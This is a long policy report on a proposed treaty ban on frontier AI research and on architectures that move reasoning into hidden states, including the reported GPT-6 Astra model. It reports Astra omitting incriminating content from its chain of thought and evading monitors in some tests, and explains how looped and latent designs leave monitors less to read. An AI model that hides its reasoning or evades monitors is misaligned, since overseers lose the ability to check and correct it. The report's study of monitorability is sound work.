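The evidence for steady progress is strong, but much of that progress comes from better data, which a ban on new architectures would not affect. Restricting data is harder. Scher (2026), the draft's lead author, says in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, that improvements in data could be difficult to detect and define. He suggests limiting the share of AI-generated text or the subjects the data covers. The argument that progress can come in jumps rests mostly on one example, the transformer. The argument about other approaches is even more speculative, since the draft names candidates such as brain-inspired AI without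 showing that any is close to working.

In *Why a research ban?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with anyone who carried on, much as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage. The 99.9 percent figure is a guess, but the underlying point is sound, because most AI research depends on salaries, investors and open publication, and a company cannot easily raise billions for illegal work.

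Scher gives a more cautious estimate, which he calls speculative, that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before the agreement. At a factor of 3 a year, the compute requirement drops tenfold in about two years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same drop would take 21 years with 10% of the effort and 210 years with 1%. Even 21 years would be a large success for the agreement. But progress might fall by less than effort, because the people who continued might be unusually able or determined, and the easiest discoveries might need few people.

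The calculation also assumes that the agreement survives for decades. Some safety researchers who prefer a slower, supervised build-up of AI have run war games of such agreements and report that the agreements often break down. The researchers also fear that a ban would hold back alignment research, which would leave the world less prepared if the agreement collapsed.

### Monitoring the researchers

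Article IX would require each country to have an agency that enforces the ban. The agency would keep track of which researchers work close to restricted topics, explain the rules to them, and punish violations severely enough to deter others. It would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so a researcher who stumbled on a much better architecture could report it without publishing it.

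The draft does not specify penalties, though Scher expects they could include prison. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. They also discuss paying scientists to do other work. Their model is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

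Under the draft's international checks, American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and would track where they work. Auditors from the two countries would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies.

How practical this is depends on how many people officials must follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. They started from the contributor lists of six models, which total 2,708 names, and allowed for companies that publish no such list. The people most critical to frontier development probably number only in the hundreds, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

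The drafters estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That estimate is reasonable for work that requires a large company's chips and engineers. Interviewing 5,000 people a year would take 20 interviews a day, assuming 250 working days. But developing a new architecture doesn't require such a company, as the transformer showed, so the agencies might have to interview the conference attendees too. That would take 280 interviews a day and still miss a talented student who had never been to a conference.

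Interviews are also unlikely to expose a secret project run by the researcher's own government. The draft lets that government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, such as Chinese officials pressuring an American scientist or the reverse, but few people will describe the project while their own government's officials listen.

The draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. Anyone reporting a violation in good faith could stay anonymous, and governments would have to protect them from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent a report. Other countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues leave out cash rewards because a government might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying it. Scher is more favourable to rewards and points to the American securities regulator, which gives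 informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

### The list of approved methods

The agreement would also control new architectures by restricting training runs above 10²² FLOP to the list of approved techniques. Inspectors would read the training code before each run and reject it if it used any other technique.

Regulators can ban a dangerous architecture by name only if they know about it. A list of permitted methods avoids this problem because any new architecture is illegal in medium-sized runs until the technical body approves it. The list also reduces the value of secret research. A group might discover a better design on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and large clusters would be under inspection. Scher considers these inspections especially valuable for this reason. They could not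 stop the group from using its design on hidden chips or in declared runs below 10²² FLOP.

Scher's paper sets out 28 possible measures for enforcing a research ban, some familiar and some not yet usable. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly. He thinks automated checks would work best inside known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found restricted research, so they would not see trade secrets. But the inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code. They would also need to know that nobody had tricked the AI system and that it was not itself trying to sabotage the check.

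Other measures on the list would change researchers' working lives more. Researchers in controlled areas might have to register their plans before starting and submit results before publication. They might work in secured rooms without personal devices, on computers with software that records what they do. Police might run sting operations, posing as recruiters for an illegal project. Scher also includes lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He lists these measures as options for further study and says some might prove undesirable.

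### Projects too small to find

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects. They admit that smaller ones, such as work on an alternative to current AI, might involve "only a few researchers and commonly available hardware". The ban would be hardest to enforce against these small projects, which limits on chips also do the least to contain.

The same difficulty applies to new architectures within deep learning. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would need less than an hour to repeat all the experiments that Barnett counts for the original transformer paper. Barnett found that about half of recent innovations needed no more than eight H100s, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could have produced them. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

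Small groups would still need more chips to test their ideas in large models, and those tests would attract more attention. Isolated researchers would also lose the colleagues and published results that speed up research now. Some might give themselves away by publishing for ideological reasons. A ban could slow a small group considerably even if nobody detected it. But one leaked document could spread an idea worldwide if the idea worked well enough at small scale to convince people, as the transformer did.

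If intelligence agencies find something suspicious, a country can request an inspection of the site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters use as a model, the inspected country has no right to refuse, yet according to Scher, no country has ever demanded such an inspection. The American and Chinese intelligence services would have to make up for the weak inspection process, and each country would be expected to run its own verification effort.

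### Vague limits and political abuse

A researcher threatened with prison needs to know what is illegal. The draft makes legality depend on where the research might lead, which is often unclear even to experts. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and his paper does not settle which research governments should ban. A group building a general system could also claim to be building a tool for scientific discovery. The exemption for applications would make this a plausible defence, and officials would have to judge the group's intentions.

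The Research Controls division could reduce the uncertainty by answering questions in advance and publishing examples, which would make the safe areas clearer over time. But the division would have strong reasons to be cautious, since approving the wrong project might help cause a catastrophe, while refusing a harmless one would do it little harm. Cautious scientists would avoid whole subjects so as not to stray into banned research. Scher and colleagues expect little damage to fields outside AI, but say the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI.

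Governments could also abuse the system, because a state that tracks where scientists work, reads their files and approves their publications can use the same powers against critics. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the risks, and says that some of his measures would need extremely careful safeguards. As a last resort, the draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes on projects abroad that aim at superintelligence, and violations of the research rules are among the possible grounds.

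Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement for authoritarian purposes, but argue that doing nothing is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, they write, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already run extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control could limit abuse.

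This reply depends on how likely superintelligence is without the agreement. Someone who expects it within a few years may reasonably accept closer monitoring of several thousand scientists, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now for a remote benefit. The proposed safeguards are also weakest in countries without independent courts or a free press. Shared control there would mean oversight by foreign governments, which have their own interests.

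### When AI systems do the research

Article IX is designed for research done by people. Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers become less useful as AI systems take over the work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI systems can replace the experts, after which it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Measures that rely on a researcher's family or career don't apply to a model, and anyone holding its weights can copy it.

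Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI models as well as how they train them. Scher discusses software that examines users' requests and the models' answers for signs of restricted research. This monitoring would have to cover almost every relevant cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Users could also disguise their requests. Governments could instead let chips run only approved models. Regulators would then need to show that an approved model could not do AI research, but nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

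Scher also considers preventing such models from existing. An agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This would also make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses, and it would not affect capable models that people had already downloaded.

Automation does remove one objection, since constantly monitoring an AI system's work raises fewer legal and moral problems than constantly monitoring a person. But Scher and colleagues designed their draft mainly to control training, because it was not obvious to them in August 2025 that existing systems could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warn that checking how people use models will become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments wait until systems are more capable.

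### Lowering the compute cap instead

Governments could leave research free and tighten the compute cap as methods improve. A 2023 open letter calling for an international AI treaty proposed this, with a procedure for lowering the cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, also relies on hard legal caps on computation. These proposals avoid most of the problems of Articles VIII and IX, because inspectors can count chips without questioning scientists and nobody has to decide whether a paper advances general intelligence.

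The drawback is that inspectors must eventually check much smaller computers. According to MIRI, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit that starts at 16 H100s must fall to one H100 after two and a half years, and to an ordinary PC after about three and a half to four and a half. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, the limit would fall to an ordinary PC in roughly two years.

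Regulators might have longer than that. The starting limits are cautious, and models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. If danger begins at 100 times the draft's limits, regulators could wait about four years before lowering them if algorithms improve at the slower rate, or two years at the faster one. Nobody knows how large the margin is, so regulators would have to risk either restricting harmless computers or reacting too late.

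The MIRI draft would both ban the research and let the technical body lower the thresholds if research continued anyway. Even an imperfect ban would help. If it slowed progress to a tenth of its current rate, the limit would reach ordinary PCs in 35 years instead of three and a half. Whether that is worth monitoring thousands of scientists depends on how long the world needs to solve alignment. A compute cap alone could be enough for a delay of a few years, but it is unlikely to last for the decades the draft is meant to cover.

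Training a model across many small clusters could undermine either approach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes simulations by Robi Rahman, who used published experiments to estimate how well such training would work. He found that a developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, divided into units too small to trigger monitoring. Article VIII would restrict further research on such methods, but the experiments he used are already public. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting how much unregistered hardware anyone can own.

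## GPT-6 Astra: an architecture that makes reasoning harder to read

Scher and colleagues want to restrict new architectures mainly because these architectures save compute. In September 2026 the debate shifted to designs that hide a model's reasoning, after The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used one in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has said little about how Astra works. But academic researchers have published several designs for reasoning without text, with test results that give a fair idea of what such a design can do and what its drawbacks are.

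### How much a word can carry

A model's top layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, but the model passes only the chosen token back to the bottom layer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. In one of the models described below, a token can carry at most 16 bits, while a hidden state consists of 5,280 numbers that each take 16 bits to store. The hidden state therefore has 5,280 times as much space, although the model may use only a little of it.

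Later tokens can look up earlier results through attention, but each layer can read only what lower layers produced. If layer 80 of a 100-layer model computes a useful result, only the top 20 layers can build on it unless the model outputs it as text. Designs for latent reasoning, which is carried in these internal numbers, avoid this restriction in different ways.

### Coconut: vectors in place of words

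*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a project at Meta, introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that removes the words from part of a model's reasoning. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. The software then feeds the last layer's hidden state back into the first layer, where the next word's embedding would normally go, and repeats this a fixed number of times. A second marker switches the model back to language to write its answer. The model outputs no words in latent mode, so an overseer cannot read that part of the reasoning.

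An ordinary model has never received a hidden state as input, so Hao and colleagues had to teach a model to use them. They first trained it on problems with full written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with one or two hidden-state vectors, later the second step as well, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text. This training doesn't require a vector to express the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next.

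They tested the method on GPT-2 with school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles (ProntoQA and ProsQA). They designed ProsQA so that the model has to find a path through many statements, some of which lead nowhere. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
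| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same staged training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Direct answer | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Reasoning without words appears to have a clear advantage on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a vector's ability to hold several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one. To check this, they made the model switch back to language after one or two vectors and measured how likely it was to name each concept next. In one puzzle, the most likely concept after the first vector had a probability of only 0.33. After the second vector, a concept on a different branch had a probability of 0.87, so the model had evidently kept more than one branch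 open.

But the blank tokens did almost as well on ProsQA, even though they don't feed a hidden state back into the first layer. Most of the improvement there must have come from the staged training. GSM8K is the only one of these tests where feeding back vectors made a clear difference, and written reasoning still beat Coconut on it by almost nine percentage points.

Coconut is also awkward to train. A problem with six vectors needs seven passes through the model in sequence, while ordinary training handles all positions in a text at once. The method also depended on written solutions to learn from, and without the staged training that used them, it did worse on GSM8K than answering directly. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that existing methods of replacing written reasoning with vectors do worse than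 written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights. Commercial models are far larger, so Coconut itself is unlikely to replace their chains of thought.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, kept the words and added more computation before each one. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into vectors, the middle four form a loop, and the last two choose the next token. The loop starts from random numbers *s*₀ and repeats

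*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

where *R* stands for the four looped layers and *e* for the vectors from the first two. The text enters again on every round, which keeps the calculation tied to the question. With *r* loops, the model performs 4 + 4*r* layers of computation per token. At 32 loops that makes 132 layers.

The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they used only the last eight loops to calculate corrections to the weights. Two early attempts failed. In one, the hidden states for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the output of its previous loop, so it performed no better with 32 loops than with one. The researchers solved the problem by changing how the layers keep their numbers in range and lowering the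 learning rate.

To see what looping contributed, Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that passed through the middle layers only once.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without looping | 180 billion | 2.2% | 73.2% |
| Huginn, early version, 32 loops | 180 billion | 10.2% | 80.6% |
| Huginn, final version, 32 loops | 800 billion | 42.1% | 93.5% |
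| Huginn, final version, 1 loop | 800 billion | 0.0% | 47.1% |

Huginn's performance clearly depends on looping, especially on problems that take several steps. The comparison with the twin is less fair than it looks, because the looped model did many times more computation for each token. OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, is a better comparison. Geiping and colleagues say that training Huginn took about as many operations as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while OLMo 2 took about 1.7 × 10²³. OLMo 2 scored 66.2% on GSM8K. It had better data and a more careful final stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show that looping wastes computation, but it also gives no sign that looping reduces the computation needed for training.

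Huginn's GSM8K scores also come from tests where the model saw eight worked solutions and could write out its own steps, so it was reasoning in text as well as looping. The model loops for each token, then has to choose a word before it can go on. A looped design therefore adds hidden computation between words without removing the words, whereas Coconut removes them.

Two of Huginn's features make that boundary less firm. Anyone running the model can change the number of loops, and the researchers got their best GSM8K score, 47.2%, with 64 loops and weights averaged over the end of training. They could also start each token's loops from the final state of the previous token's loops instead of random numbers. This worked without extra training, and the model needed one or two fewer loops on average. Unwritten results can then pass from one token to the next, much as they do in Coconut.

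Looping takes more time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is another full pass through the repeated layers, so the wait for each token grows with the number of loops. The memory needed to store results for attention grows in the same way. Geiping and colleagues cut this memory by keeping results from only four loops at a time, with no loss on a test of conversation. They could not avoid the extra computation, although the model could stop looping early on easy tokens.

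### Sending the hidden state back with the word

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, developed mostly at Microsoft, writes ordinary text and sends the hidden state back alongside it. The next input to the bottom layer is

*u*ₜ = (*W*ᴴ *h*ₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, *e*ₜ is the embedding of the token just written, and the two *W*s are tables of weights. σ turns each number in the second part into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. In effect, the token controls how much each part of the hidden state contributes to the result.

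Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback does not increase the total number of sequential steps. A 100-layer model that writes 50 tokens performs up to 5,000 with or without it. In an ordinary transformer, those steps have to pass through a written token, which an overseer can read, at least every 100 layers. But with the feedback, all 5,000 can follow one another through hidden states while the model writes text alongside them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to measure such unwritten chains, and later proposals for rules rely on that measure.

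Training was the practical obstacle, because feedback from one token to the next would force the computer to process a text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues avoided this by running the whole text through the model once without feedback, shifting the resulting hidden states one place to the right, and running the model again with those states as input. In a test with a billion-weight model, 75% of the training batches used a single pass without feedback, 22% used two passes and 3% used three. The model stayed stable for a thousand rounds of feedback, but when the researchers left out the three-pass batches, it became unstable once the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

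The billion-weight models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. This rose to twice as much text when the researchers ran the prompt through the model two or three times. On some maths and programming tasks, their models approached ordinary models trained on up to five times as much. Writing each token took less than 1% more computation. The models also often produced shorter reasoning, as expected if they needed to write down fewer intermediate results. Shorter reasoning saves the developer money and leaves a monitor with less to read.

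A developer can add the feedback late, starting from a partly trained ordinary model. An inspector who checked the architecture only at the start of a training run would miss it.

### Why a company might want these designs

The extra passes use additional compute, so a fair test would give an ordinary transformer the same amount. A reader raised this point on the *Full-bandwidth transformer* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and discussing papers. One of the researchers replied that they had lacked the resources for such a study and had no conclusive answer.

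Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) did that study in November, with a similar design, in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. They trained models with 60 million to 778 million weights on varying amounts of text, for up to four passes. Feedback raised the training compute per token by 20 to 27%. With 400 tokens of distinct text per weight and a budget of two passes, models with feedback still reached the same accuracy as ordinary models with 44 to 48% less compute, because the ordinary models gained little from the second pass. With 12.5 tokens per weight, models with feedback needed 8% more compute to reach the same accuracy.

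These savings assume that both models have the same number of weights. But an ordinary transformer that is 20 to 27% larger does slightly better with the same training compute and text, according to the formula that Huang and colleagues fitted to their results. So at the sizes they tested, latent feedback doesn't help a developer get around a limit on training compute. Its main benefit comes after training, because the smaller model is cheaper to run and needs less memory, which matters to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

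Researchers are still improving these designs. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets each part of the network use all the deeper layers of the previous token instead of only the top one. In a mixture-of-experts model with four billion weights, this raised the average score on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per token.

Latent feedback would also interfere with speculative decoding, a drawback that these figures omit. Many companies use speculative decoding to speed up their models. A component that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses at once. *Feedback Shortcut* (2026) explains that with latent feedback, checking one guess requires the hidden state from the guess before it, which the model is still computing. The paper proposes training the guessing component to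 supply a substitute for that hidden state. Without such training, substitutes lower the quality of the output.

### The request to developers in 2025

In July 2025, more than a year before the Astra report, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations asked companies to consider this problem before building such a model. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cited Coconut and Huginn as examples of research that could leave developers unable to read a model's reasoning.

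Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why that reasoning is readable today. Transformers need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they tend to write it out on easier ones too. A new architecture can remove the need, leaving the overseer to rely on the tendency, which later training might weaken or the model might override. Korbak and colleagues also warn that the text can mislead even when a model needs it, since it may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

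The paper's recommendations are mild. Companies should develop tests of monitorability, publish the results in the safety report that accompanies a new model (the system card), and consider the scores when deciding what to train or release. Before using a new architecture whose reasoning cannot be monitored, developers "might consider whether to proceed", and if they release the model, they should record the decision in the system card. The paper sets no limit that a company must not cross. It also warns against firm promises to preserve chains of thought in their present form, since some methods of shaping a model's reasoning might make the model safer but its text less reliable.

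Korbak and colleagues also list threats to monitorability that are unrelated to architecture. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the chain of thought drift from normal English. If developers penalise a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Training the final answers to look good can have the same effect indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning. Anyone who blames a new architecture for a decline in monitorability has to rule out these causes first.

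Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, as did the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Fourteen months later, they were arguing about whether OpenAI had done what the paper warned about.

### The press report and OpenAI's answer

The Information published its story on 1 September 2026. Its anonymous source called Astra's technique "recurrent depth". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on LessWrong, the story compared Astra's design to the one Geiping and colleagues introduced.

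Hashim quotes Greenblatt as saying that the report, if accurate, could mean "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo was equally alarmed. Pachocki and several colleagues at OpenAI quickly criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said, as Fortune reports, that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. As evidence that overseers could still monitor the model, he said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's statement.

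Astral Codex Ten illustrates the figure with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. Data then pass through eight layers, and overseeing the model is much like overseeing an ordinary eight-layer one. Developers have added layers for years without anyone objecting, going from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. OpenAI has not disclosed the number for GPT-4, but the blog supposes it is 120. On that assumption, Astra could do at most 240 layers of work before it had to write a token.

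Huginn, for comparison, performs 132 layers of computation at its usual 32 loops, hardly more than the figure assumed for GPT-4. At 64 loops it performs 260, which would exceed Pachocki's factor of two. So an overseer learns fairly little from knowing that a model uses loops. The number of loops matters much more, as does whether the model can carry unwritten results from one token to the next. Pachocki's figure, if accurate, settles the question about loops, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the depth of either model.

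### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI had already introduced a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as how well an overseer can identify particular features of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This is less demanding than requiring the text to describe everything the model did, because a chain of thought can leave out most of the computation and still reveal that the model plans to cheat on a test.

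By this standard, Astra did worse than the model before it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI states that monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model succeeded under some conditions. In response, the company began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, as it already did for internal use. It says this monitoring uses significant compute. That may offset some of the savings from running a more efficient model.

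If monitors catch less, more depends on the model behaving well when nobody is checking. An OpenAI essay on alignment says that future systems must hold to human values whether or not they believe they are being supervised. It also says that developers find it hard to be sure how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Readable reasoning is most helpful in those situations.

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on LessWrong, OpenAI ruled out two causes of the decline: architectural changes, including the use of recurrent depth, and training that directly targeted the chain of thought. OpenAI's explanation is that more capable models can do more without writing out their reasoning and can better control what they write. The post calls this extremely bad news if true, because monitorability would then fall with every improvement in capability, whatever design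 a company chooses.

### Critics and defenders of the design

Like Raschka, defenders of recurrence think looping affects visible reasoning much as building a larger model does. Raschka compares looping to the step from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, someone who objects to Astra's loops should object just as strongly to a competitor that adds ordinary layers. Raschka also thinks the journalist may have misunderstood the technique.

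The LessWrong post on Astra's architecture accepts this for two models of equal depth, but its author worries more about looped models because developers can increase their depth later. Training a deeper ordinary model is slow and expensive, and developers can't add layers once it is in use. A looped model can go through most of its training with few loops and then run with many, after little or no extra training. Geiping and colleagues did something close to this with Huginn, which rarely used 64 loops in training. A company could therefore release a model at a depth that safety researchers accept and increase the number of loops afterwards.

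Astral Codex Ten offers some reassurance that companies will take looping only so far. Each loop uses computing power that could have produced more written reasoning, so beyond some point more loops aren't worth the money. Repeating a layer also adds no new knowledge, whereas adding a new layer would. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to reason through a long problem entirely in vectors, because models learn to reason largely from text that people wrote.

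The results for Coconut support that last argument, since it failed without written solutions to imitate. The full-bandwidth transformer weakens the argument, because Wang and colleagues trained its feedback on ordinary text, with no special examples of reasoning. The feedback worked because the model continued to write. Their design suggests that reasoning could become unreadable more gradually, with the model still writing fluent text while doing more of its reasoning in the hidden states. Their largest models had about a billion weights, so it is not yet known whether the same happens in a model of commercial size.

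Some critics care less about Astra's exact depth than about the precedent. Hashim describes the view that no company should trade away any monitorability for performance, because a firm norm is easier to keep than a sliding scale. If Raschka is right, though, companies already make that trade whenever they build a deeper model. A norm against loops alone would be easy to state, but it would still let companies add depth in the ordinary ways.

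Researchers who favour looping also question how reliably the written text reflects a model's reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) claims that the reasoning traces from its looped models match the final output better than written chains of thought do. If this holds up, the loops could one day give a more faithful record than the text, but the tools an overseer would need to translate that record are still immature.

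### How much of the decline comes from architecture

OpenAI claims that recurrence did not reduce Astra's monitorability. The company has the most to lose if this is false, but the claim could still be right. The system card describes a model that is better at controlling its written reasoning, and extra depth does not obviously explain this. A model can learn what to leave out of its written reasoning, either from its training data or from how developers reward it. *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises OpenAI for overlooking the data, which may now include many descriptions of companies reading chains of thought. A model could learn from these descriptions that its own reasoning is being monitored.

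The same post reports that Astra is better at solving problems without writing, an improvement that is harder to separate from architecture. More computation before each token should help with this, whether it comes from loops or from new layers. The academic results are consistent with this. Huginn solved no GSM8K problems with one loop and 42% with 32, and the models that Wang and colleagues trained often wrote less. Neither result shows that a monitor would miss more misbehaviour, because a shorter chain of thought can still contain the incriminating sentence.

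A direct test would compare two models with the same data, size and training, one with loops and one without, and count how often a monitor catches each misbehaving. Geiping and colleagues built such a pair to compare capability. The full-bandwidth transformer would make the test even easier, since its developers can run the same weights with or without the feedback. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol cannot isolate the effect of loops, because the two presumably differ in many other ways. OpenAI's December 2025 study examined how longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and pretraining affect monitorability, but did not treat architecture as a separate topic.

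If OpenAI is right, a ban on recurrent depth would have left Astra about as hard to monitor as it is now, and regulators would do better to set a minimum monitorability score for any design. If the loops did help make Astra's reasoning harder to read, banning them would have kept some of that reasoning readable, but the model would have cost more to run.

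## Proposed rules for architectures with unreadable reasoning

Researchers and industry groups have proposed four kinds of rule for companies that want to use an architecture with unreadable reasoning. The strictest would ban particular designs, and the mildest would ask companies to prefer readable ones. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested in August 2026 that companies should test each model against a monitor before using it internally. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish information about their architectures. All four target the companies that train the most capable models, so a university could still publish a new design, whereas the MIRI draft might forbid it from doing so.

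### A ban on particular designs

Some researchers want companies to promise not to train models that reason in vectors. At a July 2026 workshop on monitorability, some participants called for a ban on recurrent architectures in general.

A company can tell whether its model would break such a rule before paying to train it. But the family a design belongs to is a poor guide to how much unwritten reasoning it allows. A ban on recurrence would cover Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, because it usually carries a hidden state from one token to the next. But Redwood Research points out that a computer can do the same calculation in parallel with a modest number of extra steps. Mamba therefore has only moderately more room for unwritten sequential reasoning than a comparable transformer.

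A ban on reasoning in vectors would not cover abstract chain of thought, a method that trains a model to reason in newly invented tokens. These tokens are separate symbols, like words, but have no meaning in any human language. A ban on loops would still allow an ordinary model of the same depth.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have made a proposal that does not require a complete list. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that under their proposal, companies would commit to transparent architectures, or regulators might require them. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. The company would bear the burden of proof, but someone would still have to decide what counts as proof.

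### What readable reasoning might cost

A company that sticks to designs with readable reasoning could fall behind competitors that don't. In a 2025 paper on policy options, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call the lost efficiency a "monitorability tax". The policy they favor depends on the size of this tax.

If keeping chains of thought monitorable puts companies at only a small disadvantage, they might agree among themselves to do it. If the disadvantage is larger, a national or state government could require monitorability of every sufficiently advanced model, or refuse to buy models that fall short. A national law might drive research abroad, and governments would then need an international agreement. Delaney, Guest and Araujo think the United States and China could both see such an agreement as in their interest,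 but expect it to be difficult.

Nobody knows how much more efficient latent reasoning will be than readable reasoning by the time companies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. The three asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers to estimate this. The median estimate was a factor of 10, but the answers varied enormously. One of the paper's authors guesses that companies would abandon readable reasoning if the factor exceeded about three.

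The gains measured so far are much smaller. In the small models that Huang and colleagues tested, latent feedback saved no training compute compared with a slightly larger ordinary model, though the advantage may grow with scale. An agreement would probably be easiest to reach now, before any company has built its products around such a design.

If an agreement later collapsed, companies would apply years of accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs all at once, and capabilities might jump suddenly. The same author is undecided whether a temporary agreement would be worth that risk.

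### A preference that companies can override

The mildest of the four rules comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight.

The brief also recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a company might turn down a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Frontier Model Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

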